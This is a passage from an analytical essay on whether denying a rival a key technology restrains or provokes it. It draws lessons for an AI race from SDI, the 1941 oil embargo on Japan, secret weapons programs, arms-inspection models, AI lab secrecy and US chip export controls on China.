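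The evidence that SDI provoked a response is stronger, but the response was mild. SDI gave the Soviet arms industry an argument for new projects and made Soviet hard-liners more confident. Some of the results outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. Engineers working on countermeasures designed a gliding warhead that could avoid missile defences, and flew it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 as part of its response to a later American missile defence.

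Arms control talks had the opposite effect. After Reykjavik, Soviet officials removed the weapons experiments from the Skif mock-up because a test in space would have embarrassed their negotiators. The mock-up flew in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and work on its successor had stopped by September. Podvig concludes that the talks gave Soviet leaders an alternative to the course their arms industry was urging.

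The United States openly sought a way to neutralize Soviet missiles, and no war followed. An advocate of a commanding lead could fairly cite this, but Soviet experts had told their government that the shield was at least 15 years away and that they could beat it cheaply. If they had reported that it would stop every missile within two years, the Politburo would have faced a much harder decision.

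### How AI differs

A rival would find it harder to reach such a calm judgement about AI. Velikhov's commission could work out roughly what a space laser required, partly because Soviet engineers had spent the 1970s trying to build powerful lasers and had mostly failed. The United States would also have had to launch its weapons into orbit and test them within range of Soviet radars. Governments have no similar way to calculate when an AI system will begin designing much better successors, and they would find AI development much harder to monitor.

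The Soviet Union also had time to respond. SDI was so slow that Soviet planners expected to build their countermeasures into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s, and this was soon enough. A country seven months behind in AI might not have that long. It would also have to guess what to prepare for, because a superintelligence, unlike a missile shield, might do many different things. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence can survive advanced AI, deterrence would not protect a country's economy or its computer networks.

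A deal over AI would also be harder to define than one over SDI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, so each side had some basis for saying what the other must not do. SDI had no customers, so Reagan could have confined it to the laboratory without hurting any American industry except arms manufacturers. But AI companies earn money from the same models and data centres that a rival would fear.

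Soviet leaders gave up on copying SDI once they saw that they could defeat the American shield without building their own. With AI, however, matching the leader may be the most useful countermeasure, and stealing a finished model costs far less than building a missile shield.

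## The 1941 oil embargo on Japan

In the summer of 1941, the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped selling it to Japan. The Japanese government believed it had months to respond, whereas the Soviet government had years to respond to SDI and cheap ways of doing so. In December, Japan attacked the United States, which had about ten times its industrial capacity. The United States was not seeking a monopoly, but this is the best-known case in which a state cut a rival off from something it needed and the rival then attacked it. That makes it a natural source of evidence on whether denying technology to a rival restrains or provokes it.

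### From export licences to a full cut-off

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, largely with American materials. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) traces how the United States gradually withheld them. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, and in July Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt restrict exports that mattered for national defence. He soon stopped sales of high-octane aviation fuel and of some steel and scrap iron. In September he banned all scrap exports to Japan, which forced Japanese steelmakers to use up their stocks and run their mills well below capacity. He extended the ban to iron ore and steel in December and to copper in January 1941. The United States had supplied 80 percent of the copper Japan needed.

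Ordinary petrol was still on sale, and a British member of Parliament complained that Japan was extracting aviation fuel from it. A minister replied with American figures that put exports of motor and aviation fuel to Japan at about 13,000 tons in August 1940, up from 2,500 a year earlier (Hansard, 1941).

Roosevelt had a reason to leave most of the oil trade alone. In May 1939 his ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, had warned him that if Japan lost its oil it would probably send its fleet to take the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), according to the naval affairs website CIMSEC. Roosevelt made the same prediction to his officials in October 1940. On April 17, 1941, according to *The Descent to Pearl Harbor*, Japanese army and navy staff concluded that Japan should go to war if the Americans, British and Dutch cut off its supplies.

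Japan's talks with the Dutch about buying more oil collapsed in June. On July 2 a conference in the emperor's presence approved the occupation of southern Indochina, a French colony from which Japanese forces could reach Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. The conference resolved to go ahead even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled after the war, plays down this resolution as strong wording for what was mainly a decision to prepare. It also reports that the government and high command thought the chance of a complete economic break was no more than 50 percent.

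Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on July 26. Japanese buyers now needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release dollars for payment. Roosevelt called this a "noose around Japan's neck" that he would jerk now and then, and he meant some oil to keep flowing. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, used the procedure to refuse every request. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. Roosevelt learned that the oil had stopped when he returned from meeting Winston Churchill in August, and he let the cut-off stand. His reasons are still unclear, though Record suggests he may have thought a reversal would look like a retreat.

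### How a shrinking stock sets a deadline

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3 percent of the world's oil, but they were the only convenient producer that could meet Japan's needs.

Estimates of how long Japan's oil stocks would last depended on what they counted. Record says the stocks would have lasted 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and much less in a major war. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) gave much shorter times, such as six weeks for heavy oil and one to five months for aviation fuel, but left out what the armed forces already held. Suzuki, the Board's president, told the emperor's conference in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government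 rationed civilians (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). He added that Japan had spent 660 million yen on critical materials since late 1940 in case trade was cut off.

If Japan was going to war, it had to start well before its oil ran out, because it would need oil to capture the Dutch fields and to keep fighting until they produced enough. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another of the officers' histories, reproduces a forecast that Suzuki presented on October 30 for a war starting in early December. Japan would begin with 8.4 million tons of oil, not counting the navy's stocks at forward bases. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

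| Year of war | Oil from the captured fields (million tons) | Stock at end of year (million tons) | Implied consumption (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.30 | 0.70 | 4.75 |

At the end of the second year Japan would have had 150,000 tons left, about 11 days' supply at that year's rate of use, so it had almost no room for delay. Suzuki said that if Japan kept burning oil until March and only then went to war, it would run short by the middle of the second year and have to stop fighting. The same figures imply that without oil from the captured fields, the original stock would have lasted about 16 months of war.

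Japan faced a second deadline, unrelated to the embargo, because Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the American navy by 70 percent. In late 1941 Japan's fleet had about 70 percent of the American fleet's tonnage, and Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. In November Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, put the ratio slightly higher, at 7.5 to 10, and added that only 60 percent of American strength was in the Pacific. On those figures, Japan had a temporary lead there of 7.5 to 6.

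American efforts to deter Japan made waiting look worse to its leaders. Roosevelt had kept the fleet at Hawaii since 1940, and in 1941 he sent long-range bombers to the Philippines. *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), the record of a review by Japanese ministers and commanders that October, noted that the air forces facing Japan in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by a little over 10 percent in two months. About 4,000 more soldiers were arriving every month, and 11 new air bases would be ready early in 1942. The ministers and commanders accepted that March would be a better time diplomatically, since the Soviet Union would be weaker and Britain busier elsewhere, but they still concluded that Japan should start the war by early December.

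The navy still doubted that it could win a long war. In September, Nagano (1941) admitted in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. He hoped that Japan could seize the resources of Southeast Asia, hold a strong position and wait for the world situation to improve. He argued for acting soon because even this would be difficult by the second half of 1942.

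### The decisions from September to December

The conference on September 6, where Nagano and Suzuki spoke, set a time limit for diplomacy. Japan would decide on war if there was no prospect of agreement by early October, according to a translation of the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. Japan's minimum demands were that the Americans and British stop obstructing it in China, stop aiding Chiang Kai-shek's government, stop strengthening their bases in the region, and resume trade. In return, Japan would not use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbour except China.

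On September 24 the armed forces' two chiefs of staff pressed the government to choose between peace and war by October 15. Another reason they gave for the deadline was that they wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked from the north.

The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to keep negotiating. At a meeting at his house on October 12, the war minister, General Hideki Tojo, said the talks were stuck on the stationing of Japanese troops abroad and that he saw no chance of success. The navy minister left the choice to Konoe, who said he could not take responsibility for a war. Konoe resigned four days later and Tojo replaced him.

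At the emperor's request, the new government set aside the September decision and reconsidered. It rejected the option of continuing to negotiate and enduring the embargo if the talks failed. On November 5, it decided to go to war in early December unless negotiations succeeded by December 1. Suzuki argued that without war Japan would depend on making far more synthetic oil, which was nearly impossible, and would eventually have to yield.

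Japan made two last offers. Under Plan A, most of its troops would leave China within two years of a peace settlement, but some would stay in the north, in Mongolia and on Hainan. Plan B was a stopgap under which neither country would advance further in Southeast Asia, and the United States would sell oil again and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China. Secretary of State Cordell Hull took this last point to mean ending aid to Chiang and rejected the plan. On November 26, the same day Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii, he presented terms that required Japan to leave both Indochina and China.

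On December 1, when the emperor's conference met to approve the war, the president of the Privy Council asked whether the Americans meant "China" to include Manchuria, which Japan had controlled since 1931. The foreign minister replied that he was not sure but believed so. Japan therefore went to war without knowing exactly what peace would have required. A clear answer would have been worth having, although it might have changed nothing, since Tojo also objected to leaving the rest of China.

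### Why historians disagree about the embargo

Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster, and many Japanese leaders feared the same, but Japan attacked anyway. The political scientist Scott Sagan (1988), whom Record quotes, treats this as a failure of deterrence rather than of reason, and describes a long debate in Tokyo over "two repugnant alternatives". A threat deters only if fighting looks worse than not fighting, and the embargo had made not fighting look ruinous. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude in *Pearl Harbor* that war can occur when coercion works too well.

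Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that a country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects to keep receiving them, but good reason to fight once it expects to lose them. The Japanese papers fit this theory well. A document prepared for the September conference predicted that if Japan gave way, the United States would grow stronger and demand "more and more concessions". In this case, the state imposing the embargo had the commitment problem. The United States could cut off the oil again at any time, so a promise to supply it would have been worth little to anyone who believed the document's prediction.

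Other historians hold that Japan's aims in China made war likely with or without an embargo. Japan's decision to move into southern Indochina before it lost its American oil supports this view. But earlier American bans had encouraged the move south, because Japanese leaders expected harsher ones to follow. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, but thinks the United States might have avoided war by accepting some Japanese control over Manchuria and North China. The embargo explains when the war began better than it explains why the two countries were in conflict.

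Historians also disagree about whether Washington intended the cut-off. Edward Miller and Jonathan Utley have both studied how officials made Roosevelt's freeze harsher, and Utley writes that Acheson, Morgenthau and their allies believed strong policies would avoid war. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the oil embargo was purposeful and grew out of a policy that went back to the years after the First World War. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review, Marc Trachtenberg goes further and interprets Roosevelt's Japan policy as a "backdoor" into the war in Europe, though he rejects the charge that Roosevelt arranged the attack on Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt had predicted what an oil cut-off would do and then left one in place, so it was not purely an accident. Whatever the motive, Japanese leaders had to respond to the loss of oil, and they saw a policy that two departments had hardened on their own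 as the policy of the United States.

The embargo does not fully explain why Japan attacked the United States, since the oil was in the Dutch East Indies. Japanese commanders attacked American forces because they were sure that the United States would fight for the British and Dutch colonies, and because they didn't want American bases in the Philippines beside their route south. Record doubts that Congress would have gone to war over European colonies, and notes that in August the House of Representatives had extended the military draft by a single vote. If he is right, Japan might have taken the oil without fighting the United States.

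### When denial provokes an attack

Five conditions came together in the autumn of 1941:

1. The good was vital. Without oil, Japan's ships and aircraft could not move.
2. Japan had no substitute, because its synthetic fuel industry could not produce enough.
3. The deadline was visible. Officials could work out roughly when waiting any longer would cost them the chance to fight.
4. Another supply was within reach. The Dutch fields were weakly defended, and Germany had occupied the Netherlands.
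5. Neither side would accept the other's terms.

The last condition was partly a matter of choice. Late in 1941 Japan's ambassador in Washington, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed a return to the situation before July: Japan would leave southern Indochina, and the United States would sell it oil again. The heads of the American army and navy supported this because it would give them time to prepare, but the United States never offered Japan those terms.

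Steel and copper were vital too, but after the metal bans of 1940 and January 1941 Japan could draw on stocks and run its mills more slowly, and no forecast gave a date after which it would be unable to fight. It responded by stockpiling, bargaining with the Dutch and moving south in stages. Its different response to the oil embargo suggests that the deadline mattered a great deal, though the naval balance and the war in Europe, among other things, had also changed by late 1941. Roosevelt's original plan, which was never tried, was to continue oil shipments at a lower level. This would have pushed the deadline back and left Japan with something to lose by attacking, and it might have worked better.

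Japan's attack is enough to refute Acheson's assumption that a much weaker country will not attack a stronger one that is strangling its economy. But a single case cannot show how often denial leads to war, especially one that is famous because it did. It also cannot show which of the five conditions were necessary, because all five were present and the list was drawn from this case. Before applying the list elsewhere, such as to American controls on AI chips, a researcher would want to examine embargoes that met only four of the conditions and see whether the target still attacked.

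## Secret projects and what rivals inferred from them

A bid for AI monopoly almost requires secrecy, because a leader that published its methods would soon lose its lead. A rival government therefore has to guess how much time it has left, without the kind of figures that let Japanese officials in 1941 work out almost to the month when they would run short of oil.

Governments often overestimate rivals' hidden weapons because underestimating them could lose a war, while overestimating them mostly wastes money. Economists also argue that if the seller of a sound car can cheaply have a mechanic inspect it, buyers will take a refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the car. A government may interpret a rival's closed laboratories in the same way. This argument assumes that inspection does little harm to an honest party, which is often false for states.

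### The missing fission papers

When physicists learned in 1939 that uranium atoms could split, they openly discussed the possibility of a bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, calls that possibility "common knowledge". American physicists then began to withhold their papers, mainly to keep them from Germany.

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a secret weapon and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Nobody in America had responded to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 discovery that uranium sometimes splits by itself, either. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes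 a Soviet colleague, Igor Golovin, who recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

Flerov could learn something from American physicists' silence on fission only because they had published so much about it before. Suppose he had first put the chance of an American bomb project at 20 percent, and had expected a 90 percent chance that the papers would stop if there was a project and a 10 percent chance if there was not. Noticing that they had stopped would have raised his estimate to 69 percent.

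Stalin had better sources than the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the Kremlin's interest to secret intelligence reports that arrived soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Those reports and the urging of Soviet scientists led Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. In 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still complaining to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival in 1942 and had few resources to spare. Even so, Stalin responded much less to a suspected bomb, even with spies' reports to confirm it, than to one that had been used.

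### Wrong guesses about hidden programs

Flerov guessed right about the Americans, who themselves overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia. Many of the scientists working for the Allies were refugees who knew how good German physicists were, and they assumed the Allies were behind. But the German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and only modest work continued.

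The United States investigated Germany's bomb project through Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following April, the mission reached Haigerloch, where German physicists had built a reactor in a cave but had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flerov also went to Germany in 1945 to investigate the bomb project for the Soviet Union.

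Mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, but the project continued after the Americans discovered their mistake. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. A project started to guard against a rival can acquire other purposes, so evidence that the rival is far behind may come too late to stop it.

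Soviet secrecy in the late 1950s hid how few intercontinental missiles the country had. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate in 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had found so few missiles, but he didn't want to reveal what the planes had seen. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

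The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so Khrushchev's bluff probably left his country less safe than an honest count would have. But the bluff cannot explain the whole build-up, because Kennedy's officials already knew there was no missile gap when they settled on that number.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States really did stop developing them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, but it had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union then built Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American program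 had continued in secret. Alibek changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

Disbelief was probably not the only cause. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons in 1969, and some of its biologists used the army's interest to get funding for a neglected field. The Americans may also have undermined their own message. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing program. Still, Nixon's example is discouraging for a government that hopes to show restraint with AI, because commercial and military AI can look much alike from outside, as vaccine and weapons research can.

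### Why a state with nothing to hide may hide it

Inspections could in principle have settled all these questions. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse them. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

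In their model, a suspected state can secretly try to arm in any period, at a cost k and with a probability λ of success. The other state detects an attempt with probability τ. The agreement saves the two sides a total of S, and successful arming would leave the cheat better off by G than punishment would. The suspected state gains nothing by cheating as long as δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k, where δ is again the value of a benefit next period relative to one today.

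Suppose that the whole stake is worth 10 and δ is 0.9, as in the earlier bargaining examples. A conflict now would be worth 5 to the inspecting state and 4 to the suspected one, so it would waste 1. Successful arming would raise the value of a conflict to the suspected state from 4 to 8. An attempt to arm uses up 0.1 and works 20 percent of the time. The agreement then holds only if the inspecting state would catch at least 61 percent of attempts. It needs no inspectors if its spies and satellites can do that. Otherwise, the suspected state has to open up to inspection, but the model's formulas imply that the agreement fails if the intelligence gained raises the value of a conflict to the inspecting state from 5 to more than about 5.3, a gain of about 3 percent of the stake.

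Cheating is harder to deter when progress is faster. If the chance of success per period were 30 percent instead of 20, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because a breakthrough would too often arrive before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that a state can arm only modestly in any one period. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, but less obviously so for an AI that speeds up AI research.

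Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had also successfully hidden weapons work before, and much of that work came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. So in 2002 the lack of direct evidence did not reassure American intelligence agencies. They expected Iraq to hide its programs well, and their conclusion that the programs still existed rested almost entirely on presumption.

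Arms agreements are easier to reach when they don't require inspections. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman think cyber weapons would be much harder to limit than warships because they are not large objects that are easy to distinguish from civilian goods. AI models have the same disadvantage. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments that want to curb a military technology also want to keep its civilian uses.

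Inspections of American AI sites should be less threatening because private companies own most of the sites and they do not double as army bases. But the evidence that would reassure a rival, such as training methods and records of what the computers are doing, is also what the rival would need to catch up.

### What AI companies keep to themselves

The leading companies use and test models that they haven't released, so outsiders cannot measure the American lead from products alone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, covers how much AI was speeding up research at one of these companies. METR saw extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that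 could accelerate other AI developers". In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, METR (2026) had listed only five redacted passages.

This document shows the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, since Anthropic could not prove how fast it was moving without helping others move faster. METR reduced the problem by saying what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its findings depended on that evidence. That helps a reader who trusts METR, but a Chinese official has no particular reason to trust an American evaluator whose text an American company could redact.

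Public statements can also differ from private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between the public and private versions is small, but a suspicious reader who learns of it may wonder which other public figures are too low.

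Chinese analysts may not treat such omissions as ordinary business confidentiality. In a study by Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers saw American state power in AlphaGo. DeepMind, a London-based company with an American owner, had been unusually open about that work, broadcasting its Go matches and publishing its methods in a scientific journal. Researchers who saw state power there will probably see it in models that a company keeps to itself.

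Rivals of the United States would now have some reason to be suspicious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This could be restraint, but the NSA is also America's code-breaking agency, and an outsider can't tell whether it is checking a dangerous model or planning to use it.

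### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its AI had helped find, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither affected systems in use. On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found more serious weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government first. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards.

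VandeHei traces the affair to private conversations that began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

The secret was kept for months and caused alarm when part of it emerged. On December 2, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" from discoveries it did not specify (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to judge the danger while cryptocurrencies plunged. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption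 Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) claimed more than the agency had announced. Most of these people were in friendly countries and had no reason to fear an American attack, yet they still jumped to an alarming conclusion.

Reaction in China was quieter, at least in public. The state broadcaster CGTN covered the warning in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), and The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Shanghai news outlet, reported both the warning and the reassurance in neutral terms. Chinese officials do not appear to have responded in the first few days, and a few calm news stories are weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence agencies think. On November 30, researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities had credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's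 *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

Chinese military writers sound more worried. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time the US takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has been dispersing its missiles and has built about 320 silos, though it also has other reasons for this.

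Western governments also have to guess about China, since any forecast about another state's secret operations is almost bound to be speculative. In November 2026 China's foreign ministry objected to a British warning that China was "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028, calling the claim speculative, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

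Rivals know from the December statement that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which is a large part of what a competing team would want to know before starting. They do not know how serious the weaknesses are. The companies had a good reason to reveal this much, since users need time to replace their encryption. But the partial disclosure also gives rival governments a reason to hurry, and they may assume the worst about the weaknesses.

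### When secrecy calms

Rivals cannot react to a lead they don't know about. Britain read German Enigma messages for much of the Second World War, and Germany kept using the machine because it didn't know. In some race models, knowing that a rival is close makes both sides cut corners, so concealment can also slow a race.

Revealing a real lead can provoke rivals. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, publicly described how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year, and some historians see the speech as one of the reasons. A milder example comes from AI. After Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do, Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese company 360 Security, presented a tool in June 2026 that he called comparable. He said such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands", according to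 Lepore (2026), in *China develops extremely 'powerful weapon' that has flipped the AI race*.

Secrecy can prevent a war when a rival underestimates the leader's progress and cause one when the rival overestimates it. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival whose cost of war was 2 attacked if it saw more than a 26 percent chance of a decisive shift in power. Suppose the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage but the rival puts the chance at 15 percent. The rival will attack only if it sees proof. If the leader is nowhere near such an advantage but the rival puts the chance at 40 percent, the rival will attack unless it sees proof that it is wrong. Secrecy therefore suits a leader who is further ahead than others think, and rivals distrust secrecy partly because they can work this out.

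Secrecy also keeps rivals calm only until they discover the project. If a secret has a 5 percent chance of leaking each month, it has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year and a 29 percent chance of lasting two. The governments most worried about such a project also spy the hardest. The Manhattan Project stayed largely hidden from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which had agents inside it.

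Secrecy is therefore more likely to prevent conflict over a single discovery, such as a flaw in a cipher, than over a whole bid for AI monopoly. A bid needs enormous data centres and thousands of staff, and American leaders have already talked about winning. Rivals will know that a project is under way and will be unsure only about how far it has got. Since December they have also known that American companies and the NSA can keep an important discovery secret for months, so they will find it harder to assume that silence means nothing has been found.

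## Chip export controls and China's response

The United States publicly restricts which chips Chinese companies may buy, and China has had four years to respond. These controls are a current example of technology denial, so China's response is some evidence of whether denial restrains a rival or provokes it.

Advanced chips are a chokepoint because AI needs them in huge numbers and very few companies can make them. Algorithms and know-how spread easily, but chips are physical goods with a narrow supply chain, as Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security*. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers,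 according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chipmakers can approach this level of detail with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but at greater expense.

### The controls from 2018 to 2026

Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and Egan dates the first American controls on chipmaking equipment to 2019. In October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration extended the controls to AI chips. Policy has changed direction several times since then:

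| Date | What the United States did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
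| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, Nvidia's new chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

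The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. At the end of the year, it approved sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the US rules' measure of processing performance. The H200 decision followed a meeting between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping and gave the US government 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

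Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In November, while Congress was investigating smuggling, the company said it was no longer shipping the chips.

The latest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of processing performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import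 restrictions (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

These reversals affect Chinese planning even when they go in China's favour. A Chinese company that has seen Washington block a chip, allow it and then allow a better one has to assume that Washington could block the better one too, so it has a reason to support Chinese suppliers even while it can buy American chips.

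### How China responded

Chinese companies got many of the restricted chips anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, that would be around a million chips. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

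Much of that gap is innocent, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. That is close to the $12 billion that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, expects to earn from its own AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that Wrought posted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

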